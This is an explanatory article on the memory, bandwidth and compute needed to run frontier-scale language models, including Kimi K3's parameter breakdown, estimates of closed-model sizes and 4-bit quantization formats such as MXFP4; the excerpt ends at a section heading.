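# Memory and compute required to run frontier-scale language models

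## What has to be in memory for a language model to run

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. It consists of a small amount of code and a large file of learned numbers, called parameters or weights. A large model has hundreds of billions or even trillions of them. Training sets their values, and running the finished model, called inference, reads those values without changing them.

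To run a language model, a machine has to keep all the model's weights accessible and read them again for each piece of text it produces, though many recent models use only a selected part of them each time. The number of weights and the bytes each one takes therefore largely determine whether a model can run on a home computer, in an office or only in a data centre.

### Parameters, tokens and the forward pass

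Language models work on tokens, which are usually words or parts of words. The program looks up a list of numbers for each token, then passes that list through a stack of layers. Each layer multiplies the list by large tables of weights, and the result goes to the next layer.

Llama 2 13B, for example, is an older and fairly small model from Meta. It has 40 layers, which process each token as a list of 5,120 numbers. *All About Transformer Inference*, a chapter of the online textbook *How To Scale Your Model*, divides the model's 13 billion parameters into three groups. The feed-forward parts of the layers, which process each token on its own, contain 8.5 billion. The attention parts, where a token draws on the tokens before it, contain 4.2 billion. The remaining 0.3 billion convert tokens into lists of numbers and back.

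One trip through all the layers is called a forward pass. It produces a probability for each of the 32,000 tokens in the model's vocabulary, and the program picks one of them as the next token. Compute is usually measured in floating-point operations (FLOP), each a single addition or multiplication. Each weight is used in about one multiplication and one addition per token, so *Inference Economics of Language Models* (Erdil, 2025) uses 2 FLOP per parameter per token as a rule of thumb for short texts. For the 13-billion-parameter model, that comes to 26 billion FLOP per token.

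A forward pass normally produces one new token. Each token depends on the ones before it, so the program appends the new token to the text and runs the model again. An answer of 500 tokens takes about 500 passes. To avoid reprocessing the whole text on every pass, the software stores some intermediate results for every earlier token in a key-value cache, and each new pass then processes only the newest token. This saves a great deal of arithmetic but uses additional memory, sometimes a lot of it.

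### Prefill and decode

All of the prompt's tokens exist at the start, so the software can run them through the model together, in a phase called prefill. The model then produces the answer one token per pass, in a phase called decode. Both phases use the same weights and layers, but they put the most load on different parts of the machine.

How well hardware can run a model depends on its memory capacity, memory bandwidth and arithmetic speed. Capacity is the number of bytes the memory can hold, bandwidth is the number of bytes the processor can read from it each second, and arithmetic speed is measured in FLOP per second. As an example, a model with 70 billion parameters at 2 bytes each, or 140 GB, could run on a single Rubin GPU, the 2026 generation of data-centre accelerator. An accelerator is a processor built for this kind of arithmetic, with its own fast memory. According to NVIDIA's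 June 2026 datasheet, the chip has up to 288 GB of memory, up to 22 TB per second of bandwidth and a speed of up to 4 × 10¹⁵ FLOP per second on 16-bit numbers. These figures are preliminary.

Decode is limited by memory bandwidth. To produce one token, the chip has to read all 140 GB of weights, which takes 6.4 milliseconds, while the accompanying 140 billion FLOP take 0.035 milliseconds. The arithmetic units are therefore idle more than 99% of the time, and faster arithmetic would not raise the output above roughly 157 tokens per second for a single user. In prefill, arithmetic is the limit. With a prompt of 4,000 tokens, the same chip still reads the weights only once, in 6.4 milliseconds, but it uses each of them 4,000 times, so the arithmetic takes 140 milliseconds.

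*A Systematic Characterization of LLM Inference on GPUs* (2025) traced memory traffic inside GPUs and found that prefill reuses the weights it has loaded, while decode reloads them for each token, which limits its speed. Dividing memory bandwidth by the size of the weights predicts real speeds fairly well. In *Gemma 4 Day-1 Inference on NVIDIA DGX Spark*, a post on NVIDIA's developer forum, a user ran a 31-billion-parameter model on a small desktop machine with a memory bandwidth of 273 GB per second. The weights took 62 GB, so the ceiling was 4.4 tokens per second, and the measured speed was 3.7.

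Bandwidth largely determines how fast a model writes, but the memory must also be large enough to hold the weights and working data. If they do not fit, the program normally stops with an out-of-memory error. It can instead leave part of the model on disk and read it in when a pass needs it, but the disk's bandwidth then limits the speed. In *HyPAIC*, Ha, Rhee and colleagues (2026) simulated the same kind of desktop machine with models too large for its memory and got single-digit tokens per second, which they call impractical. They work for the memory maker SK hynix and propose a faster kind of flash memory as the remedy, so they have an interest in that conclusion. The slowdown is still consistent with a disk's bandwidth, though whether a few tokens per second is too slow depends on the user.

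### The memory budget

*Optimizing AI Inference Across the Deployment Stack* (2026) splits the peak memory of a running model into four terms, which in words are:

**memory = (total parameters × bytes per weight) + key-value cache + activations + software workspace**

The first term is usually the largest. It counts all parameters, including those that a given token does not use. Many recent models are mixtures of experts, in which each token passes through only a few of many sub-networks. This cuts the arithmetic per token but not the storage, because the next token may need different experts, so all of them have to stay in memory (Patel and Singh, 2026, *AI Hardware Accelerators for Large Language Models*).

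Developers commonly release weights as 16-bit numbers, or 2 bytes each, and anyone can then round them to fewer bits, which loses some accuracy. For a dense model (one that uses all its parameters for every token) with 70 billion parameters, the weights take 140 GB at 16 bits, 70 GB at 8 bits and 35 GB at 4 bits.

The cache needs memory in addition to the weights, and it grows with the length of the text. For Llama 3 70B with cached values at 16 bits, Patel and Singh give a cache size of 1.3 GB for about 4,000 tokens and 42.9 GB for about 128,000. The following totals combine the weights and the cache for one user, excluding activations and software overhead.

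| Bits per weight | Weights alone | With a 4,000-token text | With a 128,000-token text |
|---|---|---|---|
| 16 | 140 GB | 141 GB | 183 GB |
| 8 | 70 GB | 71 GB | 113 GB |
| 4 | 35 GB | 36 GB | 78 GB |

In the bottom right corner, where the weights are stored at 4 bits and the model is given a very long document, the cache is larger than the weights, so the model needs more than twice the memory of the weights alone.

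All users share one copy of the weights, but each user needs a separate cache. *Efficient LLM Inference* (Davies, Crago and colleagues, 2025) gives memory figures for Llama 3 405B, which has 405 billion parameters. The weights take 405 GB, and one user with a text of 64,000 tokens adds 17 GB. Thirty-two such users add 541 GB, for a total of about 946 GB (all figures converted from the paper's binary units).

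Activations, the intermediate numbers computed during a pass, take little memory by comparison, because the software can discard each layer's results soon after the next layer has used them. How To Scale Your Model estimates that one set of activations for an 8,000-token prompt takes about 80 MB in the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2.

The last term is overhead, which people most often forget. A user of vLLM, a widely used open-source program for running models, describes a typical case in the forum thread *How to understand OOM and foresee memory usage*. The model had 27 billion parameters and was labeled 4-bit, so its weights should have taken 13.5 GB. They took 19.8 GB when loaded, nearly 50% more (logged as 18.47 GiB, a binary unit about 7% larger than the GB). The user's RTX 5090 card has 32 GB, but the program still ran out of memory at a modest context of 16,000 tokens.

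Part of the gap exists because a "4-bit" model also stores scaling factors for its rounded weights and often keeps some layers at higher precision. According to the log, vLLM had also loaded a small extra component for drafting tokens ahead. It is not clear from the thread how much each of these contributed, but as usual, the model takes more memory than its parameter count times its bits per parameter.

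The serving software takes up the rest of the memory, and the amount depends heavily on its settings. In *Memory Creep on DGX Spark*, another post on NVIDIA's forum, a user loaded a 19 GB model file with vLLM's default settings, and memory use rose to 117 GB on a 128 GB machine. Most of that was cache space that vLLM had reserved for many simultaneous requests that would never come. With trimmed settings, the total fell to 32 GB, including 6 or 7 GB that the operating system was using before the model started. The command in the post counts in binary units, so the true figures are probably about 7% higher. This is one person's log from one machine, so it doesn't establish a general ratio, but it shows that the memory in use on a running server can be far more than the model requires.

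### Four classes of machine

The machines that people use for this work fall into four rough classes by late 2026. Capacities here are the makers' labels.

The smallest setup is a PC with one consumer graphics card, which has 24 or 32 GB of fast memory. *Bench360* (Stuhlmann, Fadel Argerich and Fürst, 2025) tested data-centre cards with 24 GB and fitted models of 7 to 9 billion parameters at 16 bits per parameter, or 24 to 32 billion at 4 bits.

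Workstations and desktops with large memory come next. Most of the affordable ones have unified memory, a single pool shared by the CPU and GPU. NVIDIA's DGX Spark, at $4,699, and AMD's Ryzen AI Halo each have 128 GB. By Ha and colleagues' estimate, that holds at most 227 billion parameters in a 4-bit format, with no room for the cache. Apple (2026) announced a Mac Studio with up to 512 GB and scheduled that version for late October. NVIDIA's DGX Station, at the top of this class, has 748 GB and costs around $80,000.

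The third class is the server with eight accelerators, the standard building block of AI data centres. In the Rubin generation, its eight GPUs have 2.3 TB of memory in total. The largest class is the rack, which has 72 GPUs with 20.7 TB of memory in total, joined by fast links so that software can treat them almost as one machine.

| Class | Typical memory, late 2026 | The 70-billion-parameter model (weights only) |
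|---|---|---|
| One consumer card | 24–32 GB | Does not fit, even at 4 bits |
| Workstation or large-memory desktop | 128–748 GB | Fits at 8 bits in 128 GB, at 16 bits in the larger machines |
| Eight-accelerator server | 2.3 TB | 16 copies at 16 bits |
| Rack of 72 accelerators | 20.7 TB | 147 copies at 16 bits |

Desktops and data-centre servers differ far more in memory bandwidth than in capacity. The eight-GPU server has about 4.5 times the memory of the largest Mac Studio, but nearly 150 times the bandwidth (a combined 176 TB per second against 1.2). A desktop can hold models that until recently required a server, but it reads them from memory far more slowly and can serve far fewer people at once.

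### Why running a model takes less than training it

None of these machines could have trained a large model in a reasonable time. During training, each forward pass is followed by a backward pass, which computes how every weight should change. The computer has to keep intermediate results from the layers, for every token in a very large batch, until the backward pass has used them. It also keeps running statistics for every weight, called optimizer state, which it uses to set the size of each change.

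How To Scale Your Model compares the memory needed to run and to train the 13-billion-parameter Llama 2. Running it takes 26 GB for the weights at 16 bits, plus cache. Training it might take 40 GB for the weights, 100 GB for the optimizer state and around 2.5 TB for stored intermediate results. The last figure depends on the batch size and on how much the developer recomputes instead of storing, so the overall ratio of about 100 to 1 is only illustrative.

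The gap in arithmetic between training and running a model is much wider. Patel and Singh estimate that training Llama 3 70B on 15 trillion tokens took 6.3 × 10²⁴ FLOP. At 2 FLOP per parameter, producing one token takes 1.4 × 10¹¹ FLOP. Training therefore took as much arithmetic as generating 45 trillion tokens, which would take a single copy about 28,000 years at 50 tokens per second. Developers finish training in weeks or months by spreading the work over thousands of accelerators. Running one copy of the trained model requires only enough memory to hold the weights and enough bandwidth to read them at a tolerable speed.

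This holds for one copy of the model, but a company that serves millions of people runs many copies. Erdil notes that the total cost of running models is now comparable to the cost of training them, and in some cases higher.

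## How many parameters frontier models have

Only some developers publish how many parameters their models have. Moonshot AI, a Chinese company, released Kimi K3 in July 2026 with 2.8 trillion parameters. It is an open-weight model, meaning anyone can download the weights. The machine-learning writer Sebastian Raschka, in *Kimi K3 Architecture Notes*, called it by far the biggest open-weight model at that point. OpenAI, Anthropic and Google do not publish the sizes of their best models, so outsiders have to estimate them, and two estimates for the same model can differ by a factor of five or more.

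Most very large models now have two parameter counts, the total and the number used to compute any one token, called active parameters. Kimi K3 has 2.8 trillion total parameters but only 104 billion active ones, because it is a mixture of experts.

### How a mixture of experts works

A mixture of experts keeps the attention part of each layer but replaces the single large feed-forward part of a dense model with many smaller ones, the experts. When a token reaches such a layer, the program does the following:

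1. It multiplies the token's list of numbers by a small table of weights, the router, which gives one score per expert.
2. It selects the experts with the highest scores. In Kimi K3, that is 16 out of 896.
3. It runs the token through each selected expert.
4. It adds up their outputs, giving more weight to experts with higher scores.
5. It also runs the token through any shared experts, which process every token whatever the router's scores, and adds their output to the sum.

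The result goes to the next layer, which has its own router and experts. Training sets the weights of the router and experts together, and any specialisation among the experts develops during that process, without anyone assigning them subjects.

The experts that a token skips still have to stay in memory because later tokens may use them. If K3's router chose at random, any one token would skip a given expert with a probability of 880/896, and 500 tokens in a row would skip it with a probability of about 0.00012. K3 has 82,432 of these experts across its layers, so a 500-token answer would leave only about ten unused. Real routers do not choose at random, and a short text on a single topic probably leaves more experts idle. But there is no way to tell in advance which ones, and a server that handles many users at once will need practically all of them.

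Developers also try to make the router spread tokens evenly. On a large system the experts sit on many chips, and if one chip holds several popular experts, the others must wait for it. *Kimi K3* (2026), Moonshot AI's launch post, describes a method called Quantile Balancing, which sets the allocation of tokens directly from the distribution of the router's scores.

A freeCodeCamp tutorial traces how expert designs have changed over a few years. Mixtral, an early open-weight example, sent each token to a few full-size experts. DeepSeekMoE divided the work among smaller experts and added shared ones. *LatentMoE* (2026) then proposed shrinking the token's list of numbers before it reaches the experts, so that each expert can work with smaller tables. K3 uses a version of this method.

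Smaller experts do not necessarily make a smaller model. *NVIDIA Nemotron 3* (2025) explains that the developer can add more experts, and select more of them per token, while keeping the cost of running the model roughly the same. NVIDIA trained two models with identical settings on 1 trillion tokens, each with 73 billion total and 8 billion active parameters. The standard model had 128 experts and used 6 per token. The other shortened the token's list from 4,096 numbers to 1,024, had 512 experts and used 22 per token. It did better on every task NVIDIA tested. NVIDIA was testing its own design, at less than a thirtieth of K3's size, but the result explains why the number of experts in new models has risen into the hundreds.

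### Deriving Kimi K3's size

Moonshot AI's model card, *Kimi K3*, gives enough detail to account for most of the model's 2.8 trillion parameters by hand. K3 has 93 layers, one dense and 92 containing experts. The model normally represents each token as a list of 7,168 numbers, but each expert layer shrinks the list to 3,584 before passing it to the selected experts.

An expert consists of three tables of weights. Two of them each turn the 3,584 numbers into 3,072, and the program combines the two results by multiplication. The remaining table turns the 3,072 numbers back into 3,584. One expert therefore has:

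**3 × 3,584 × 3,072 ≈ 33 million parameters**

All the routed experts, meaning those that the router chooses among, come to:

**33 million × 896 experts × 92 layers ≈ 2.72 trillion parameters**

A token uses 16 of the 896 in each layer:

**33 million × 16 experts × 92 layers ≈ 49 billion parameters**

The routed experts therefore make up 98% of the parameters a machine has to store, but less than half of the 104 billion that a token uses. The other 55 billion or so belong to parts of the model that process every token. This estimate is consistent with the stored total, since the routed experts' 2.72 trillion parameters plus roughly 0.06 trillion is 2.78 trillion. *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report* gives 2.78 trillion total and 104.2 billion active parameters, which are less rounded than the model card's figures. *Kimi K3* (2026), the technical report itself, gives the same totals in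 rounded form.

SemiAnalysis, a research firm that follows the chip industry, lists the dimensions from the model's configuration file on its *Kimi K3* page. The following breakdown uses them to show where the other 55 billion parameters are, part by part, leaving out a few very small tables.

| Part of the model | Stored (billions) | Used per text token (billions) |
|---|---|---|
| Routed experts | 2,722.7 | 48.6 |
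| Shared experts, two per layer at full width | 12.2 | 12.2 |
| Tables that shrink and re-expand the token's list | 4.7 | 4.7 |
| Attention, 69 layers of Kimi Delta Attention | 30.4 | 30.4 |
| Attention, 24 layers of Gated MLA | 5.6 | 5.6 |
| Routers and the one dense layer | 1.3 | 1.3 |
| Vocabulary tables | 2.3 | 1.2 |
| Vision encoder | 0.4 | 0 |
| **Sum** | **2,779.6** | **104.0** |

Both sums match the published figures to within rounding, but they rely on two inferences. First, the attention rows assume that every attention layer has one full-size gate table, as the option names in the configuration file suggest. Without those tables, the active count would be about 8 billion below the published figure. Second, the active column leaves out the input vocabulary table because the program looks up only one row of it per token. The total would round to 2.8 trillion even if either choice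 were reversed, because most of the parameters are in the routed experts.

The 55 billion active parameters outside the routed experts are easy to overlook. Before Moonshot published the active count, *Kimi K3 Reveals How a Giant Frontier AI Model Works*, an article from the education company DeepLearning.AI, estimated it at 50 billion, about half the actual figure. Moonshot had already announced the total size and the number of experts in use, but the estimate probably counted only the 16 routed experts per layer, which come to about 50 billion on their own.

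At 2 FLOP per active parameter, K3 needs about 208 billion FLOP per token on a short text. A dense model with the same 2.78 trillion parameters would need 5.6 trillion, or 27 times as much. K3's weights take up roughly 1.6 TB in the mostly 4-bit format that Moonshot distributes.

### Other models with published sizes

The following models show how widely the two counts vary among developers that publish both.

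| Model | Total parameters | Active parameters | Active share |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kimi K3 (July 2026) | 2.78 trillion | 104 billion | 3.7% |
| DeepSeek V4 Pro (2026) | 1.6 trillion | 49 billion | 3.1% |
| A.X K2 (August 2026) | 688 billion | 33 billion | 4.8% |
| K2-Horizon, largest version (November 2026) | 375 billion | 23 billion | 6.1% |

The DeepSeek figures come from *Dissecting the Kimi K3 Technical Report*. *A.X K2 Technical Report* (2026) describes a model built for a South Korean government programme to create a national foundation model. *K2-Horizon* (2026) covers a family of models, from one for phones with 0.9 billion parameters up to the one in the table.

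Only K3 and DeepSeek V4 Pro are clearly frontier-scale by the late-2026 standard of about 0.8 trillion total parameters. A few others are around that size, including Moonshot's earlier Kimi K2.5 and K2.6, which have about 1 trillion. *The Capability Convergence Hypothesis* (2026) mentions a mixture-of-experts model with 2.4 trillion parameters, which its developer previewed on July 19, 2026, three days after Moonshot announced K3. People outside the company can't verify that figure until they can download the weights.

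For an open-weight model, anyone can add up the sizes of the tables in the file, so the total is about as certain as any figure in this field. The active count is slightly less certain because developers can differ on whether to include vocabulary tables. The figures also apply only to particular versions. Raschka's notes on K3 mention a November update called K3.1 Pro, which may not be the same size as K3.

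The active share in the table ranges from 3% to 6%, and the total doesn't determine it. K3 stores 1.7 times as many parameters as DeepSeek V4 Pro but uses 2.1 times as many per token. Knowing a model's total or active count is therefore not enough to work out the other very precisely. This matters for closed models, where some evidence is mostly about active parameters and some is about the total.

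### What outsiders know about closed models

A parameter count quoted for a closed model may be the developer's disclosure, someone else's claim, or an estimate from indirect evidence. People often treat all three as equally reliable.

The best-known unofficial figure is 1.8 trillion total parameters for GPT-4, which OpenAI released in March 2023. The figure has circulated since that year and is plausible, but OpenAI has not confirmed it. Elon Musk has stated sizes for models from xAI, which he runs. He is in a position to know them, but a chief executive's remark is much weaker evidence than a specification or a file that people can inspect. He has also made claims about the size of Anthropic's models without giving evidence, and these deserve little weight.

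One way to estimate a model's size is to work backward from the speed and price of the service. Producing text requires reading the active weights from memory for every token, so a faster model is probably smaller if the hardware is the same, and a cheaper one probably needs less hardware. In December 2024, the research institute Epoch AI used this reasoning to estimate that GPT-4o, OpenAI's main model at the time, had about 200 billion parameters. If that estimate and the figure for GPT-4 are both right, GPT-4o was about a ninth the size of GPT-4.

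Estimates of a model's size from its generation speed depend heavily on assumptions, as K3, whose true size is public, shows. According to the DeepLearning.AI article, K3 produced 62 tokens per second through Moonshot's service in July, or one every 16 milliseconds. Hardware that reads 10 TB per second can read about 160 GB in that time, which would be 160 billion parameters at 8 bits each or 320 billion at 4 bits. A different guess about the number of chips would change both figures. K3 actually has 104 billion active parameters, fewer than either estimate, and 2.78 trillion in total, far more than either. An experienced analyst would do better, since hardware and typical settings are partly known and prices provide a second check. But the result would still depend on how the company runs its servers and how much profit it takes, and errors of a factor of two are common.

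### Estimating size from what a model knows

Bojie Li of Pine AI, an AI start-up, tried to avoid these problems in *Incompressible Knowledge Probes* (2026) by estimating a model's parameter count from how many obscure facts it can recall. A model cannot work out the year a minor museum opened, as it can the answer to an arithmetic problem, so it must have stored that fact in its weights. Earlier studies found that models can store about 2 to 4 bits of factual knowledge per parameter. A model that recalls more rare facts should therefore have more parameters.

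The test has 1,400 questions in seven levels of difficulty. Many ask for founding years and other details of universities, journals, bridges or small towns. Another 345 name a computer scientist and ask for the person's field and one paper, system or other item associated with them. Li sorted the questions using six reference models of increasing size. A question belongs to the fourth level, for example, if the fourth model answers it correctly and the third does not. The hardest level contains questions that none of the six could answer.

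He then gave the test to open models of known size and fitted a line relating their scores to the logarithm of their total parameters. The line in the current edition of the paper is based on 93 models with 135 million to 1.6 trillion parameters. A model with ten times as many parameters scores about 16 percentage points higher on average. To estimate the size of a closed model, Li finds the number of parameters that corresponds to its score on the line.

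This works surprisingly well for open models. Li removed each model from the fit in turn and predicted its size from the others. The typical prediction was off by a factor of 1.5, and 86% were within a factor of three of the actual size. Some were far worse, such as the predictions of about 490 billion parameters for NVIDIA's 70-billion-parameter Nemotron and about 18 billion for Meta's 109-billion-parameter Llama 4 Scout.

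Among mixture-of-experts models, scores tracked total parameters more closely than active ones, which makes sense if facts are spread over all the experts. The difference may be smaller than it looks, because most of the open models in the sample have between 10 and 40 billion active parameters, and a strong relationship is hard to find over such a narrow range. Still, this is the only method here that estimates the total directly, and the total determines how much storage a model needs.

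### The dispute over GPT-5.5

The first version of the paper used a line fitted to 89 open models to estimate that OpenAI's GPT-5.5 has 9.7 trillion parameters, and that number spread widely online. Two outside researchers then reran Li's published code and found two serious faults.

One error was in the scoring. Li subtracted points for wrong answers, which penalizes models that guess. Small models guess often, so their scores on the hard levels should have fallen below zero. According to the paper, scores could go negative, but the code raised every negative level score to zero. That made the small models look better than they were and flattened the line relating score to model size. On a flatter line, the same lead in score corresponds to a much larger model, so the estimates for the top models rose sharply.

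The other fault was in the questions. The reviewers flagged 131 of the 1,400 as ambiguous or wrong, often because several researchers or places shared a name. Most of the flagged questions were hard. After the reviewers corrected both faults, their estimate for GPT-5.5 was about 1.5 trillion parameters, with a 90% interval from 0.26 to 8.3 trillion. They took the large change in the estimate as a sign that the method was unreliable, and did not propose 1.5 trillion as the true size.

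Li largely agreed. In a public reply, he listed results from 12 combinations of scoring rules and reference models, with estimates for GPT-5.5 ranging from 1.9 to 10.4 trillion parameters. He wrote that the method could not yet reliably estimate the sizes of closed models, and that AI agents had produced the paper, code and data in about four days without outside review.

He has since revised the paper. It now subtracts nothing for wrong answers, drops 89 faulty questions and gives intervals alongside its estimates. Li also credits the two reviewers for their corrections. Some of the revised figures:

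| Model | Score | Estimated total | 90% interval |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.5 | 82.6% | 4.7 trillion | 1.5–15.1 trillion |
| Claude Fable 5 | 80.5% | 3.5 trillion | 1.1–11.2 trillion |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | 79.5% | 3.0 trillion | 0.9–9.6 trillion |
| Grok-4 | 76.6% | 2.0 trillion | 0.6–6.3 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.6 | 75.1% | 1.6 trillion | 0.5–5.1 trillion |
| Claude Opus 4.8 | 61.9% | 0.24 trillion | 0.07–0.75 trillion |

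The revision is a clear improvement, but small changes in recall still change the estimates a lot, because one percentage point of score corresponds to 16% in size on Li's line. Letting DeepSeek V4 Pro reason before it answers, which adds no parameters, raised its score by 17 points and its estimated size by a factor of 12. That was the largest gain among 30 models, and the average was only about 2 points, but a reader who has just one score for a closed model cannot tell how much reasoning raised it.

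Refusals cause an even bigger problem, because newer models often decline to answer when they are unsure, and the revised scoring counts a refusal the same as ignorance. Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4 scored 21.5 points below the older Claude 3.7 Sonnet, which would make it about 22 times smaller, but on one of the harder levels it refused 85% of the questions, against 15% for the older model. The last row of the table is probably wrong for the same reason. It would mean that Anthropic cut its Opus model to about a seventh of its size between versions 4.6 and 4.8, but the later version refuses far more often. Li therefore treats the figures for models that refuse often as lower bounds.

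The fit also includes only two model sizes of around 1 trillion parameters or more, roughly 1 trillion (Kimi K2.5 and K2.6) and 1.6 trillion (DeepSeek V4 Pro), so every estimate above 1.6 trillion is an extrapolation. K3, at 2.78 trillion, would be a valuable addition. The method further assumes that all developers train on broadly similar data. If a company left out obscure web pages or relied more on synthetic text, it could build a very large model that knows few rare facts, and the method would underestimate its size.

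The older OpenAI models allow a partial check against the other evidence. GPT-4 scored 68.6% on the revised test, which corresponds to about 620 billion parameters, with an interval of roughly 200 billion to 2 trillion. The widely reported figure of 1.8 trillion is near the top of that interval. GPT-4o scored 65.4%, which corresponds to about 390 billion parameters, with an interval of 120 billion to 1.2 trillion that includes Epoch's figure of 200 billion. The methods do not contradict each other, but this is weak support because intervals this wide would include most plausible estimates.

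### What range the evidence supports

A range of about 1 to 10 trillion total parameters seems defensible for the largest closed models of 2026, but any single number within that range would be a guess.

The best argument for the lower end compares two models directly, without using the fitted line. On the sixth of Li's seven levels, GPT-5.5 answered 67% of the questions correctly. DeepSeek V4 Pro, which has 1.6 trillion parameters, answered 17% correctly, or 46% when allowed to reason first. Unless the two companies' training data differ greatly, GPT-5.5 probably stores more facts than a model with 1.6 trillion parameters can, or at least more than DeepSeek V4 Pro does. GPT-5.5 is therefore unlikely to have fewer than 1 trillion parameters, though the reviewers' interval includes sizes below that.

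The upper end is more of a judgement call. Li's interval for GPT-5.5 extends to 15 trillion parameters, while the reviewers' extends to 8.3 trillion. Both intervals come from largely the same questions and answers, so their overlap is not independent confirmation. The top of Li's range also depends on extrapolating the fitted line to nearly ten times the size of the largest model in the fit. K3 is some evidence that a model does not have to be that large to be competitive. Moonshot reports that K3 trails Claude Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol overall but beats the other closed models the company tested, including GPT-5.5. However, performance is a poor guide to size because better training can make a smaller model more capable, and the leading companies could be running models several times larger than K3.

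Active parameter counts are even less certain. If closed models used the same 3% to 6% of their weights per token as the open models above, they would have between 30 billion and 600 billion active parameters, a range too wide to be very useful.

K3 is the best starting point for working out what hardware a frontier model needs, because it is close to the frontier and its size is public. At the same number of bits per weight, a closed model with 1 trillion parameters would need a little over a third of K3's storage, and one with 10 trillion would need about 3.6 times K3's storage.

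## Bytes per weight: number formats and quantization

At 16 bits per weight, Kimi K3's 2.78 trillion parameters would take up 5.56 TB, but the files that Moonshot distributes take up 1.56 TB because they store most of the weights in about 4 bits each. Other people have since made versions that average fewer than 2 bits per weight. The rule for turning a string of bits into a number is called a number format, and storing weights in a format with fewer bits is called quantization. Quantization is the most common way to fit a large model on a smaller machine, though the model loses some accuracy.

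### Numbers in 16, 8 and 4 bits

Most developers train large models in BF16, a 16-bit format that works like scientific notation in base 2. One bit holds the sign, 8 bits hold an exponent and 7 hold a fraction. The weight 0.021, for example, equals 1.344 × 2⁻⁶. The exponent bits record the −6, and the fraction bits round 1.344 to the nearest 1/128, so the machine stores 0.020996. (FP16, an older format, has 5 exponent bits and 10 fraction bits, which gives finer steps over a narrower range.)

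Eight-bit floating point works the same way with fewer bits for the exponent and fraction. The usual version for weights is E4M3, named after its 4 exponent bits and 3 fraction bits. It rounds 1.344 to the nearest eighth, 1.375, so the weight becomes 0.0215. E4M3 can't represent anything above 448 or any positive number below about 0.002, so software normally combines it with a scaling factor that brings the weights into range.

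Four bits can distinguish only 16 values. INT4, the integer format, uses the evenly spaced whole numbers from −8 to 7 and multiplies them by a scaling factor shared by a group of weights. FP4, the floating-point format, has a sign bit, 2 exponent bits and 1 fraction bit, so it is also called E2M1. It can represent 0, 0.5, 1, 1.5, 2, 3, 4 and 6, and their negatives. These values are closer together near zero, where most of a model's weights are.

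| Format | Bits | What 0.021 becomes | Error |
|---|---|---|---|
| BF16 | 16 | 0.020996 | 0.02% |
| FP8 (E4M3) | 8 | 0.0215 | 2.3% |
| FP4 (E2M1), scale 1/64 | 4 | 0.0234 | 12% |
| INT4, scale 0.090/7 | 4 | 0.0257 | 22% |

The two 4-bit rows assume that the largest weight in the group is 0.090. INT4 comes closer than FP4 to the original value for some other weights in the group.

### Blocks that share a scale

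A single scaling factor for a whole table of weights would not work well at 4 bits, because one unusually large weight would force a coarse scale on millions of small ones. The newer formats therefore divide each table into short blocks and give each block its own scale. In MXFP4, the format Moonshot chose for K3, a block has 32 weights in FP4 and one 8-bit scale. All 8 bits of the scale are exponent bits, so it is always a power of two. The storage per weight is:

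**(32 × 4 bits + 8 bits) ÷ 32 = 4.25 bits**

MXFP8 uses the same arrangement with 8-bit values, which comes to 8.25 bits per weight.

NVIDIA's NVFP4 groups weights into blocks of 16 and gives each block an 8-bit E4M3 scale, which can take values between powers of two. The smaller block raises storage to (16 × 4 + 8) ÷ 16 = 4.5 bits per weight. Each table also has one 32-bit factor, which adds almost nothing to this average. *Hardware-Native Joint Sparse-Quantization for Trillion-Scale Mixture-of-Experts* (Lee, Lee and Alistarh, 2026) gives the formula for the scales. The software divides the largest magnitude in each block by 6, the largest FP4 value. It then uses the table-wide factor to rescale the results so that the largest equals 448, the maximum E4M3 value, and rounds them.

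### Rounding a block by hand

This example shows how MXFP4 works on a block of six weights: 0.090, −0.050, 0.033, 0.021, −0.012 and 0.003. A real block has 32. The steps below follow the conversion code for tiny-random/kimi-k3, a miniature model with K3's structure that developers use for debugging.

1. Find the largest magnitude, 0.090, and divide it by 6, which gives 0.015.
2. Round that to a power of two. The closest is 2⁻⁶, or 0.015625, and this is the block's scale. The file stores the exponent plus 127, so the scale byte is 121.
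3. Divide every weight by the scale and round the result to the nearest FP4 value.
4. Write down the 4-bit code for each value.

To use the weights, the machine multiplies the FP4 values by the scale again.

| Weight | Divided by the scale | Nearest FP4 value | Code | Restored weight |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.090 | 5.76 | 6 | 0111 | 0.0938 |
| −0.050 | −3.20 | −3 | 1101 | −0.0469 |
| 0.033 | 2.11 | 2 | 0100 | 0.0313 |
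| 0.021 | 1.34 | 1.5 | 0011 | 0.0234 |
| −0.012 | −0.77 | −1 | 1010 | −0.0156 |
| 0.003 | 0.19 | 0 | 0000 | 0 |

The errors are between 0.002 and 0.004, which hardly matters for the largest weight but wipes out the smallest.

If the first weight were 0.9 instead of 0.090, the scale would be 2⁻³, or 0.125. The weights 0.021, −0.012 and 0.003 would all become zero, and 0.033 would become 0.0625, nearly twice its true value. Dividing 0.9 by the scale gives 7.2, above the maximum of 6, so the software would reduce that weight to 0.75. NVFP4 uses its additional quarter of a bit per weight for smaller blocks and a finer scale, so an outlier like this affects 15 neighbours instead of 31, and the finer scale can avoid most of the reduction in the outlier.

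### Quantization after training and during it

The simplest way to quantize a finished model is to round every weight to the nearest available value, as above. More careful methods run sample texts through the model and choose rounded weights that change each layer's output as little as possible, even if some weights end up further from their original values. Both are forms of post-training quantization, which anyone who has the weights can do, usually within hours.

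A developer can instead train the model with the rounding already in place, which is quantization-aware training. *QAT*, a community blog post, goes through one training step:

1. The training program keeps a 16-bit copy of each weight, for example 0.00347182.
2. It rounds the copy to 4 bits, which in this case gives 0, and runs the forward pass with the rounded value.
3. It measures how wrong the model's output was.
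4. It computes how the weight should change, ignoring the rounding. Otherwise, the answer would almost always be "not at all", since a tiny change to a weight rarely changes its rounded value.
5. It applies the change to the 16-bit copy.

Small changes accumulate in the 16-bit copy of each weight until the weight rounds to a different value. Meanwhile, the other weights adapt to the rounded values. After training, the developer can discard the 16-bit copies.

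Moonshot did this for K3, starting with supervised fine-tuning, the first stage after pre-training, according to its launch post. It used MXFP4 weights and MXFP8 activations, and gave broad hardware compatibility as the reason. In *Kimi K3 GGUF*, hudabey, who converted the model for home use, notes that Moonshot has not released a higher-precision version. People outside Moonshot therefore can't measure how much quality K3 lost by using 4-bit weights, and can only compare the 4-bit version with smaller ones.

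### Where K3's 1.56 TB comes from

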